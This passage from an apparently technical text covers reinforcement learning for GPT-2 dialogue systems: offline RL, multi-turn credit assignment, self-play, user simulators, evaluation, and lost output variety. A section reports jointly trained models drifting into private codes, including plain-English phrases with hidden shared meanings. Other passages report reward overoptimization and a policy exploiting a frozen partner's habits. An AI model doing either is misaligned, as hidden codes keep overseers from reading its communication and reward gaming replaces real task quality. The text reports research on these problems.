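$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto p(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

With $\eta=0$ this is the maximum likelihood model. In the earlier example, "soup" had a probability of 0.05 after "Try the" and an advantage of 0.95, while every other token had an advantage of -0.05. At $\eta=4$, the probability of "soup" rises to 0.74.

Snell and colleagues first tried to train a policy with exponential weights, but found this somewhat unstable, probably because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the gradient. In the hotel example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 would make the best reply count about 3,000 times as much as the worst. Steering avoids those weights but requires running an extra network for every token.

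"Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning" reports that ILQL earned more reward in dialogue than earlier offline methods. It also reports that a model trained with ILQL on a mixture of toxic and harmless comments wrote fewer toxic comments than a model fine-tuned only on the harmless ones.

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) compared ILQL with two simpler methods on three sets of task conversations. One of the simpler methods fine-tunes only on high-scoring replies. The other labels each training reply with its score, then conditions on a high score when generating. Offline training improved on the usual methods by about 5 percent, most clearly where the usual model kept asking for the same information. But the reward measured how close a reply was in meaning to the human one, and the experiments covered only single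 turns, so the results mostly show that these methods can imitate more flexibly.

### What the logs leave out

Offline training cannot discover a good reply that nobody in the logs gave. If the best answer to "I need a cheap hotel" were to mention a student discount, and no clerk ever did, none of the weights in the worked example would make that answer more likely. GPT-2 might still generate it as one of GPT-Critic's five candidates, but the critic would have to estimate its value from its resemblance to recorded replies, and no user would correct a wrong estimate.

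A model trained on the logs can still produce better conversations than any they contain. If one clerk asked the right questions and another closed the booking well, a model guided by learned values can do both in the same conversation. Weighting whole conversations by their final result is less suited to this, because a clerk's good turns get the same score as the bad turns in the same conversation.

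Pang and He argue that training only on recorded text loses little, because exploring new replies helps only if the reward can distinguish good replies from bad ones. Results from 2025 and 2026 on larger models fit that view. Swamy and colleagues found that sampling new text helped when they used a reward model for summaries, but Gandhi and colleagues found that it made results worse when they used a language model to judge dialogue. Neither study tested the offline methods described here.

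When the reward for a GPT-2 chatbot may be unreliable, it is therefore safer to train on recorded replies. To include new replies, an engineer can let a small group of users talk to the trained policy, add those conversations to the logs and train again. The values of the policy's new replies are then based on how users actually responded.

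## Training for results several turns ahead

A reply can earn a high score and still spoil the conversation. Suppose a user writes "I need a cheap hotel", and the system answers with the name, address, price and breakfast hours of the Lodge. A reward for single replies would probably rate this above "Which part of town?" because it is more informative. But if the Lodge is on the wrong side of town, the user has to start again, while the question would have led to the right hotel a turn later. Zhou and colleagues, who developed ArCHer, say that policies trained on single-turn rewards typically pack as much as they can into one reply instead of finding out what the user needs.

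Training on a whole conversation requires a partner to answer the policy's replies. ArCHer needs thousands of conversations, but only about a hundred would be realistic with people. Most researchers therefore use a simulated user or a second copy of the model.

A program also needs a rule for ending the conversation, and that rule affects what the policy learns. Training favours short conversations if every turn loses a point, as in a guessing game, and long ones if every turn can gain a point, whether or not the user benefits.

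### Credit across 80 tokens

Suppose the system asks "Which part of town?" and the booking succeeds four turns later. At 20 tokens per turn, 80 tokens lie between the question and the reward. The discount determines how much of the reward counts towards the question:

| Discount | Calculation | Credit left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per token | $0.99^{80}$ | 0.45 |
| 0.95 per token | $0.95^{80}$ | 0.017 |
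| 0.9 per turn | $0.9^{4}$ | 0.66 |

A discount of 0.95 per token worked for GPT-2's 48-token film reviews, but here it would leave the question with almost no credit. This part of the problem is easy to fix, since a discount of 0.9 per turn equals about 0.995 per token, and a discount of 1 doesn't reduce the credit at all.

It is harder to work out which choices led to the reward. Many value networks learn by moving each prediction towards the next one, so the reward for the booking has to pass back through 80 predictions, each with its own error. If each step is a turn, it passes through only four. Zhou and colleagues proved upper bounds on the resulting error in the advantages. With turns of up to $L$ tokens and a discount of $\gamma$ per turn, the bound for a token-level network is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times the bound for a turn-level one, or 7.6 times for $\gamma=0.95$ and $L=64$. These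 are worst cases, so the gap in practice may be much smaller.

### Two copies in conversation

The idea of training a neural chatbot on simulated conversations goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016), which used recurrent networks trained on about 80 million pairs of film subtitles. When two copies of an earlier model talked to each other, they soon got stuck. One said it was 16, the other asked "16?", and the first replied "I don't know what you are talking about," which gave the other nothing to answer. From then on they traded versions of that sentence.

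Li and colleagues scored each reply with a weighted sum:

$$r=0.25\,r_1+0.25\,r_2+0.5\,r_3$$

- Ease of answering, $r_1$, is high when a maximum likelihood model considers eight dull answers, such as "I have no idea", improbable after the reply.
- New information, $r_2$, is $-\log$ of the cosine similarity between the network's numerical summaries of the speaker's last two turns. An exact repeat has a similarity of 1 and earns 0, while a similarity of 0.3 earns 1.2.
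- Coherence, $r_3$, adds the log-probability of the reply given the conversation to the log-probability of the previous message given the reply, each averaged over its tokens.

The second half of $r_3$ is the backward score that later led DialoGPT to copy its user. Here it is only one part of the reward, so copying brings less reward.

Training began with maximum likelihood and continued with the coherence reward on single replies. Two copies of the model then talked to each other, starting from a supplied line. These conversations were two turns long at first and later up to five. To avoid openings that would stall the conversation, the team kept only the 0.8 million of 10 million subtitle lines least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". In the printed formula, the total reward of the conversation multiplies the gradient of every turn, so a dull turn gets as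 much credit as a good one in the same conversation.

Judges compared the result with a model that chose its replies for coherence alone:

| What the judges compared | New model better | New model worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, overall quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies, ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Simulated conversations of five turns | 72% | 12% | 16% |

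Training for later turns barely improved the quality of single replies, and BLEU fell from 1.44 to 1.28. The benefit appeared over several turns, as intended. But the 72 percent comes from conversations between two copies of the same model, and no person talked to either system. The simulated conversations also lasted longer, 4.48 turns instead of 3.40, but this is weak evidence because the program ended a conversation when it detected a dull phrase or heavy repetition, which the reward also penalised.

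The new model often ended its replies with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" The two copies could still fall into longer loops, exchanging names and ages over and over. The network's input included only the previous two turns, and the reward $r_2$ compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker. GPT-2 can take in much more of the conversation, but $r_2$ would still not detect the loop.

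Later work tried to improve how credit is assigned to each turn. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019) applied the policy gradient to a numerical summary of the whole reply instead of to each word. With self-play, this method got higher human ratings than earlier dialogue models.

### A simulated customer

Booking systems suit simulation better than open chat, because a program can check whether the user got what they asked for. Liu and colleagues built their simulated user from a small GPT-2, which learned the customer's side of MultiWOZ by maximum likelihood. Each conversation starts with a goal, such as a cheap hotel with parking. At every turn, the simulator labels what the system just said, a program crosses off the completed parts of the goal, and the simulator writes its next message from what remains. If the database has no match, the program changes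 one of the requirements.

The simulator stayed fixed while the booking system, another small GPT-2, trained with rewards. Each turn's reward combined the share of tasks completed with a small bonus for requesting information and a penalty for repetition. With this reward, the system reached a success rate of 80.8 percent, compared with 78.7 percent when every turn in a successful conversation earned a reward of 1.

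Liu and colleagues also trained the system with an older simulator that follows hand-written rules. They then tested each system with both simulators. The results for reward training are averages of three runs:

| Training of the booking system | Success with rule-based user | Success with GPT-2 user |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 79.1% | 73.6% |
| Rewards, with rule-based user | 79.3% | 73.5% |
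| Rewards, with GPT-2 user | 80.1% | 80.2% |

The table supports their conclusion that the GPT-2 simulator is the better training partner. But success rose by 6.6 points when the system was tested with the GPT-2 simulator, which it had trained with, and by only 1.0 with the rule-based simulator. Most of what the system learned may therefore apply only to the GPT-2 simulator, though the rule-based simulator's mistakes could also limit how well any system scores with it.

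Five people graded 100 conversations for each pairing on a scale from 0 to 2. They gave the reward-trained system 1.84 for completing the task, compared with 1.73 for the system trained with maximum likelihood alone. Coherence and fluency did not change significantly. The graders read conversations with the simulator and did not act as customers.

A poor user simulator can make a good dialogue system look bad. In one test, the simulated user's input always contained its full original goal instead of the part not yet completed. A system trained with this simulated user completed 50.2 percent of its conversations with it, but 79.0 percent with the rule-based user. The likely cause was that the simulated user skipped some requests and repeated others.

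Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022) used rewards to train both a dialogue system and a user simulator in *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*. Both were GPT-2 models that read a shortened history to save memory and computing time. The joint method did well on recorded conversations and in live interaction with a simulator. But a simulator that learns can adapt to the system in ways real customers will not, for instance by stating its requirements in whatever order the system handles best.

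### Comparing turns with tokens

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, created eight tasks for comparing multi-turn training methods, with GPT-2 as the policy throughout. In three of them, the model talks to a simulated person. It has to guess an object from yes-or-no answers, guess a city with open questions, or sell a car. For the guessing games, GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 conversations, two medium-sized GPT-2 models learned one side each, and the pair generated 100,000 more. On the score scale, 50 is the average of the recorded conversations and 100 is the maximum:

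| Method | Object | City | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 57.1 | 30.0 | 44.5 |
| Maximum likelihood, best conversations only | 77.1 | 48.0 | 54.8 |
| Predicted total reward | 87.1 | 88.0 | 57.2 |
| ILQL | 82.9 | 75.0 | 46.3 |
| PPO | 72.9 | 49.9 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4, with examples but no training | 95.7 | 92.3 | 53.5 |

The third method learns to predict the total reward that followed each token in the recordings, then uses those predictions to steer GPT-2. ILQL also steers GPT-2, but it learns each token's value from its own prediction for the next token. ILQL beat the third, simpler method by 99.9 to 75.0 in a text maze but scored lower in all three dialogue tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that learning from step to step is harder with complex text, which is consistent with the 80-token problem. But all the reward methods they compared work token by token, so we can't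 tell from their results whether larger steps would help. GPT-4 may have scored high in the guessing games because the simulators were built from text written by GPT-3.5.

Zhou and colleagues made the missing comparison by testing ArCHer on the same two guessing games and several other tasks. ArCHer's network for estimating the value of each turn learns from all of GPT-2's conversations with its partner, not only the latest ones.

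In the object game, the model loses a point for each turn without a correct guess. PPO, working token by token, needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average of about -17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. That score only roughly matches the -17.3 average of the recorded games in LMRL Gym. PPO also discards its old conversations while ArCHer reuses them, so the hundredfold difference can't be credited to turn-level values alone. Reuse clearly mattered, since ArCHer's learning became unstable in the city game when it kept only its 48 most recent conversations.

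A version of CHAI that learned from new conversations improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended lower. CHAI used its value network only to select among five replies from a frozen GPT-2, whereas ArCHer also trains the model that writes the replies. Token-level estimates can still help within a turn. In the city game, where the questions are longer and more varied, ArCHer did much better with an added network that predicted the turn's advantage from the tokens written so far.

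### Private codes and drifting language

Two models trained together can do well at a task while becoming useless to anyone else. Suppose two copies of GPT-2 earn a point whenever they agree on a price. One writes "fine fine", and the other happens to settle on $100. Training makes both choices more likely, until the pair consistently uses "fine fine" to mean $100, which a human buyer wouldn't understand.

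The general problem is language drift, which *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes as a gradual loss of grammar and meaning in models trained only to complete a task. Researchers had noticed the risk earlier. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) found that negotiating agents did much better when trained to pursue their goals than when trained to maximize likelihood, but it left to later work how to make their language more varied "without diverging from human language".

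Drift is harder to notice when the sentences remain good English. Two models could come to use "It's in great condition" to mean "my lowest price is $80", a meaning only they share. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) considers this kind of drift the most severe. A KL penalty would do little to prevent it, because the sentence is as probable as ever. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied two translation models that communicated through English. Policy-gradient training caused dramatic drift, and even with a language model to keep the English natural, word frequencies moved away from those of ordinary English. Tying the sentences to images preserved the frequencies better.

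The simplest defence is to freeze the partner, since a private code can develop only if both models are learning. Liu and colleagues' booking system had a slightly higher BLEU score on recorded conversations after reward training with a fixed simulator, 19.8 compared with 19.2 before. But a model can still learn to exploit a frozen partner's habits, as Su's chatbot did with the film-dialogue model. Training with several partners helps, and engineers should always test with a partner that wasn't used in training.

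If both sides must learn, supervised updates between rounds can slow the drift. Lu and colleagues copy the current model to make a "teacher" and train the teacher on the task reward. The original model, the "student", then imitates samples of the teacher's output, and the cycle repeats. This reduced drift and improved task completion in a toy communication game and a translation game. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) combines the same cycle with continued training on human text. A review, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), reports that the combination was robust in the translation game.

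Another option is to use the reward to choose among sentences sampled from a pretrained model, without changing the model. This gave the best results with human partners in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. But according to the paper, it would probably work poorly with a general model such as GPT-2, whose samples may not suit the task at all.

### Rewards for each turn in larger models

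Papers from 2026 assign credit to whole turns but estimate it in different ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to pursue a private goal without damaging the relationship with the other speaker. After each turn, a language model writes a few yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship, and checks the reply against them. Rapport counts for more early on, and progress counts for more in the middle. PPO then gives every token in a turn the same advantage, estimated with a value network from the rewards for that turn and later ones.

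On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model talked to four different partners, with these average results:

| Training | Goals achieved | Change in relationship, -100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 42.3% | 31.1 |
| Imitation of expert conversations | 47.4% | 29.2 |
| Rewards for single turns | 48.6% | 26.0 |
| ArCHer | 41.6% | 29.4 |
| SocialRL | 52.3% | 35.8 |

Single-turn rewards helped the model achieve its goals but somewhat harmed the relationship, while SocialRL improved both. ArCHer, which learned only from the final result, had succeeded in guessing games but did no better than the original model here. SocialRL raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 points across four benchmarks and four models. Language models produced the scores throughout, but their scores for whole conversations correlated at 0.93 or more with human ratings.

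Without a strong discount, the reward could favor stalling over finishing quickly. Each turn earns up to 0.3 for its qualities, and the last turn also earns the score for the final result. If that score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every turn satisfies 70 percent of its criteria, a success in three turns earns 1.63 in total and a failure after ten turns earns 2.1. The rise in goal achievement suggests that stalling did not dominate training, but an engineer who copies the reward should check conversation length.

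Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, worked on emotional support. A judge model tracks a simulated user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions, and the reward for a turn is how much closer that point moves to zero. Suppose the distance starts at 5, rises to 5.5 after a painful question, then falls to 3 and 1. The rewards are -0.5, 2.5 and 2. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the return from the question onwards is

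$$-0.5+0.95\times2.5+0.95^2\times2=3.68$$

so the question looks bad by itself and good in hindsight. MICA uses both views. It compares the return with those of other conversations at the same turn and the immediate reward with those of all turns in the group, then averages the two advantages. It needs no value network.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, total reward only | REINFORCE++, immediate rewards | MICA |
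|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The methods received the same judgements about each turn, so summing those judgements wasted information. Training on results several turns ahead added a further 5 to 8 points over training on immediate rewards. These scores come from the benchmark that also supplied the training environment. On a separate test of emotional intelligence, the gains over the original models were only 1 to 4 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed feedback is hard to get outside a simulation.

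Wang and colleagues argue for a value network because conversations at the same turn can be in very different states. At turn five, the speakers in one conversation may be close to agreement while those in another are recovering from an insult, so an average over both is a poor standard for judging either. With their rewards, the share of goals achieved was 9.9 points higher with PPO than with GRPO. The same objection applies to half of MICA's advantage, but neither team tested the other's method.

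Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, returned to self-play, with one model playing every participant. The reward comes only at the end. The method shares it among the turns, with a decay of 0.9 per turn, and then shares each turn's advantage among its tokens. In 100 conversations between the trained model and the original 7-billion-parameter model, a GPT-5 judge scored the trained model higher on persuasion, empathy and willingness to compromise. In Werewolf, a game in which a few players hide their identity from the rest, a 4-billion-parameter model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55 to 72 percent.

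Self-play still degraded the language. One side always wins at Werewolf, so even nonsense can earn the full reward. Jiang and colleagues started from supervised training, had GPT-5 check every turn, and gave no credit to turns that mixed languages or repeated the instructions. Without these measures, training failed. Models that were too small also lost track of long conversations and echoed other speakers. Even the largest GPT-2 is smaller than the models they trained, so a narrow task with a frozen simulator suits it much better than open-ended self-play.

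## Measuring whether the dialogue improved

Reward training usually raises the reward, but a higher reward doesn't show whether people prefer talking to the new model over the old one. Most convenient measures don't show this either, because each tends to give higher scores to models trained to optimise something similar.

### Why each method wins on its own measure

Maximum likelihood training directly lowers perplexity on human replies, while reward training tends to raise it whenever the reward favours something other than what people usually write. The three replies about the weekend show how large the effect can be. The perplexities below treat each reply as a single unit:

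| Policy | Perplexity on human replies | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation of people | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| Reward target with $\beta=1$ | 3.1 | 1.06 |
| Reward target with $\beta=0.25$ | 56 | 1.94 |

The last policy nearly always asks the question. Its perplexity is 20 times as high as that of imitation, where lower is better, and its reward is almost three times as high. Neither number measures whether users enjoy the question or grow tired of it.

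Word-overlap metrics have a similar bias. BLEU and METEOR compare a reply with a recorded human one, and maximum likelihood trains the model to reproduce recorded replies. If the recorded answer is "Fine, thanks", the longer hiking reply shares no words with it and scores zero. When the overlap score is part of the reward, the bias favors the reward-trained model instead.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a training reward can diverge from the quality it is meant to measure. Human judgements at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They used its labels to train a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised against the proxy while tracking the gold score, and found that pushing the proxy score too far can lower the gold score. Lambert, who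 teaches a course on this kind of training, describes the rise and fall seen in Baldo's counselling runs as a recurring pattern.

An engineer can copy this set-up on a small scale by evaluating the dialogue model with a second scorer that wasn't used to train it. The second scorer should learn from different labels, and preferably start from a different model, or it may make the same mistakes as the first.

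### A test procedure

1. Before training, set aside several hundred dialogue histories and at least one measure that has no part in the reward.
2. Compare at least four systems: the original GPT-2, the supervised model, the supervised model with the best of several samples, and the reward-trained model. Train the last with three or more random seeds.
3. Give every system the same history, decoding method and length limit.
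4. Sample 16 replies to each of 50 histories, and one reply to each of the others. Read them in both arrangements, since some faults appear only among replies to the same message and others only across messages.
5. Have people compare replies without knowing which system wrote them. Shuffle the order, allow ties, and ask separately whether a reply is well written and whether it suits the conversation.
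6. Let people talk to each system, assigning them at random, and have them rate the whole conversation.

Decoding settings alone can change the results. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, chose the best of 16 summaries from the same model at two temperatures, and got better results at 0.7 than at 1. Reward training concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so even at the same temperature, the reward-trained model picks an odd token less often than the supervised model does. Testing the supervised model at a lower temperature as well would show whether that alone closes the gap.

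The number of comparisons limits how small a difference a test can detect. With 100 comparisons and no ties, a win rate of 55 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so two equally good systems could easily produce it. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes about 400 comparisons.

Language models now do much of this judging because they are cheap, but people still need to check them. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries with human-written ones, and had people judge a subset of 25 texts per test set:

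| Texts | Model | Wins according to GPT-4 | Wins according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Supervised | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit posts | Reward-trained | 40% | 48% |
| News articles | Supervised | 8% | 30% |
| News articles | Reward-trained | 24% | 30% |

GPT-4 agreed with individual people 69 to 74 percent of the time, which Kirk and colleagues consider good. But for news articles, GPT-4 preferred the reward-trained model three times as often as the supervised one, while people saw no difference. The sample is small, but it shows that an evaluator can agree fairly well with people on single items and still disagree with them about which system is better.

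### Fixed histories and live conversation

Giving every system the same fixed history makes the comparison precise. But people wrote all the earlier turns, so the test doesn't show how well a model replies when the history includes its own earlier turns. A model that ends every turn with "How was yours?" can do well on a hundred separate histories and still become tiresome by the fourth turn of a conversation. In the 2016 self-play experiments, by contrast, training barely improved single replies, but the trained model won 72 percent of the comparisons between simulated conversations.

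*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated a test of whole conversations. A large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the user for three turns. At each turn, a 9-billion-parameter assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and a reward model picked one to continue with. Gemini then compared the finished conversations twice, swapping their order the second time, because judges can favour whichever text comes first.

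The experiment tested a new reward model trained with 31,000 extra pairs of conversations, in which one conversation was worse at every simulated turn. The team added these pairs because standard preference data mostly contain pairs that differ only in the last turn. Conversations guided by the new reward model beat those guided by a model trained without the extra data, and the gap generally grew with the number of candidates. But Gemini had also written the extra training conversations, so some of the advantage may come from matching Gemini's preferences. No people took part in the conversations.

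A simulated user is useful for screening many versions of a system, but only tests with people can show whether the results hold for real users. Su's chatbot nearly tripled the length of its training partner's answers but halved the length of people's answers.

### The DailyDialog study

Ramamurthy and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare both kinds of training on ordinary conversation with GPT-2. The training set had 35,000 examples from DailyDialog, and the reward was the mix described earlier of METEOR and intent match (whether the reply has the same purpose as the human one). Every model used the same decoding method. For each model, three raters scored 100 replies from 1 to 5:

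| Training | Coherence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| Supervised | 3.96 | 3.59 |
| PPO | 4.18 | 3.32 |
| NLPO | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 4.13 | 3.58 |

"PPO" here means reward training straight from the original GPT-2, with no supervised stage. The PPO model scored 0.22 points higher than the supervised model for coherence (p = 0.049) and 0.27 points lower for quality (p = 0.010). A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

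The two scales seem to measure quite different things. The paper calls one scale coherence, but its rating form labels it "Fluency/Grammaticality", and its general description defines quality as how correct or appropriate the text is in context. On that reading, reward training made the sentences read better and supervised training made them suit the conversation better. This fits the comparison with the original GPT-2, in which PPO improved coherence significantly but not quality, and supervised training did the reverse.

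The three printed conversations illustrate the difference but are too few to establish a pattern. In one, a speaker asks whether the other has heard of Oulong tea and compressed tea. The PPO model replies, "I have, but it's not as strong as Oulong tea", which is grammatical but makes no sense. In another, about sharing kebabs, the supervised model's reply breaks off partway through a sentence about waiting for a bus.

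Low agreement between raters weakens the evidence. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.11 to 0.25. The significance test also appears to treat the 300 ratings of each model as independent, although they cover only 100 replies. Correcting for this would probably raise the p-value for the coherence gap above 0.05, but the p-value for the quality gap is further below that threshold.

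Three of the other p-values look like misprints. Every model had the same number of ratings, so a larger gap should have a smaller p-value. But the paper reports 0.021 for a coherence gap of 0.18 and 0.049 for a gap of 0.22. The p-values for PPO against the supervised model fit the pattern of the rest.

The paper's summary table simplifies these results, listing reward training as better than supervised training on dialogue by both automatic measures and human judgment. The automatic result is hardly independent of the reward, which consisted of METEOR and intent match, two of the benchmark's three dialogue measures. People rated reward training higher only for coherence. An equally weighted average of the two human rating scales is 3.78 for the supervised model and 3.75 for PPO.

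Ramamurthy and colleagues write that reward training alone beat supervised training followed by rewards on this task, and suggest that the supervised models were weak. But people rated quality higher when supervised training came first, giving NLPO 3.58 with it and 3.35 without it.

Most engineers would start from the supervised model, so the most useful comparison is of that model before and after PPO. Coherence rose by 0.03 and quality fell by 0.11, but neither change was significant. The run was short and the reward measured resemblance to one human reply, so the results are weak evidence of what a better reward could do. They do show why a test should measure fluency and suitability separately, and why researchers should decide in advance which matters more.

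### Three ways to measure variety

People who rate one reply at a time can't notice that the model gives the same reply to everyone, so variety has to be measured separately. Each of the common measures of variety misses something.

**Distinct n-grams** measures the proportion of word sequences in a set of replies that are different. Suppose four samples are "I went hiking" twice, "I went swimming" and "Fine, thanks". They contain seven two-word sequences, of which four are different, so the score is 4/7, or 0.57. Longer texts score lower because they repeat common sequences more often. Kirk and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of different sequences by the number expected from random draws.

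**Entropy** measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

In the weekend example, the reference model has an entropy of 0.90, and the reward target at $\beta=0.25$ has 0.22. Raising $e$ to these powers gives an effective number of replies, which falls from 2.5 to 1.2. For GPT-2, averaging $-\log p$ over the model's own samples gives an estimate of the entropy.

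**Similarity in meaning** uses a network that turns each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of replies. It detects repeated meaning that the other two measures miss. For example, "I went hiking", "I took a long walk" and "I was out on the trails" give nearly the same answer, but their distinct-sequence score is perfect because they have no two-word sequence in common.

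Kirk and colleagues measure the diversity of a model's replies using distinct n-grams and similarity in meaning. They compare 16 replies to the same input, and also single replies to many different inputs. A hotel system that always gives the same postcode for the same hotel should show low diversity among the 16 replies and high diversity across inputs. Low diversity across inputs suggests that the model gives a stock reply to everything.

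### How much variety reward training costs

The smallest model in Kirk's experiments, Meta's OPT with 125 million parameters, is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The task was summarising Reddit posts, and the reward was a model of human preferences:

| Measure of variety | Supervised, 125 million | Reward-trained, 125 million | Supervised, 6.7 billion | Reward-trained, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
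| Distinct sequences, same post | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, same post | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Distinct sequences, different posts | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, different posts | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Reward training removed most of the variety among summaries of the same post. Summaries of different posts also became more alike in the small model, but not in the large one.

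The small model's result may partly reflect a bad reward. In a side experiment, reward models of this size matched the labellers' choices 48 to 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. A policy that narrows its output to score well on such a reward loses variety without improving. Measuring a reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons before training GPT-2 on it can reveal this problem.

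Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover variety in a 7-billion-parameter model by raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to as much as 1. Summaries of the same post became even less varied, and their quality generally fell. This is puzzling because the ideal policy under a very strong penalty is the supervised model itself, which produces more varied summaries. Training must have ended far from that policy. A stronger penalty therefore may not restore variety, and its effect needs to be measured.

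In early tests on instruction following, where answers are longer, the same team found no meaningful differences in variety. They suspected that their measures work better on short texts. GPT-2's chat replies are short, so the summary results are probably more relevant to them, though they don't come from dialogue.

Later work locates much of the loss elsewhere. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through their training. Two versions had a supervised stage, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, and finally reward training. A third group had only reward training. The figures are changes in variety of meaning, as percentages of the original model's, averaged over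 15 tasks:

| Version | Supervised | DPO | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| Rewards only | – | – | -7 | 93% |

This is more consistent with Kirk's result than it seems. Kirk's supervised models learned from summaries by many different people, while the Think version learned from 2.3 million answers by just two other language models. Supervised training on such narrow data teaches a model to produce less varied output. The Instruct version started from the Think version's supervised stage, then trained on more varied sources and regained some of the variety lost in that stage. A GPT-2 chatbot that learns from human conversations is closer to Kirk's case, so it could well lose the most variety during reward training.

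The 93 percent figure also makes reward training look better than it is. On story writing, the rewards-only models kept almost all their variety, but their stories were no better than the original model's, because nothing in the reward concerned stories. On school mathematics, where the reward did apply, the Instruct version's reward stage removed 37 percent of the original variety.

Some loss of variety is harmless, because it comes from wrong answers disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from narrowing among correct answers, which accounted for 83 percent of the fall in variety on a test of following instructions and 38 percent on short programming problems. Stories from the Think and Instruct versions won over 97 percent of comparisons with the original model's, but 16 samples now contained the equivalent of about 2.6 different stories instead of 6.9. Counting distinct word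 sequences would have missed this narrowing, since the Think version's score on that measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for stories while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the earlier OLMo 2 lost diversity at every training stage, including the last, which used rewards. It used ten replies to each of 300 prompts and measured diversity from the probability a language model assigns to each reply when given the others. How much diversity is lost from training with rewards therefore depends on the data, the reward and the earlier stages, and an engineer has to measure it for each system.

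The loss of variety can also spread beyond the cases that earned a reward. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model in reward training eventually solved fewer of its training questions than the original model did with the same number of samples. Its answers had become less varied even on questions it had never solved. For a chatbot, this would mean duller replies even to messages for which training had found no better reply.

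In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy for mathematics and database queries. Before training, they sample answers from the original model and keep the correct ones to questions it handles well. They then apply a forward KL penalty to these answers, which in practice continues maximum likelihood training on the model's own good answers. The method raised success both on the first attempt and over many attempts. It would be easy to adapt to GPT-2 by mixing some well-rated replies from the supervised model into each update, but none of these studies tested it on dialogue.

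### A fair rival: the best of n replies

An engineer can also use a reward without training on it. The supervised model writes *n* replies to each message, and a program returns the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-n sampling, and DialoGPT used it when ranking 16 candidates. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation for each answer.

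Choosing the best reply changes the probability of each reply, so best-of-n is a policy with its own KL divergence from the supervised model. Let $u$ be the share of the supervised model's replies that score lower than a given one. A single sample is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1, while the best of *n* has the density $nu^{n-1}$. If no reply ever comes up twice, the divergence is

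$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives only an upper limit, though many papers treat it as the exact value. If a model has two equally likely replies, the true divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx0.69$, but the formula gives 1.84 for 16 samples and keeps growing as more are drawn. It is nearly exact for long texts that hardly ever repeat, but too high for chat in which "Fine, thanks" comes up several times in 16 samples.

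They also show that best-of-n beats a single sample from the supervised model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time when the same reward is used to pick the best sample and to judge the comparison. The single sample wins only if it is the best of all $n+1$ samples, which has probability $1/(n+1)$ if there are no ties.

| Samples | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
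| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94.1% |
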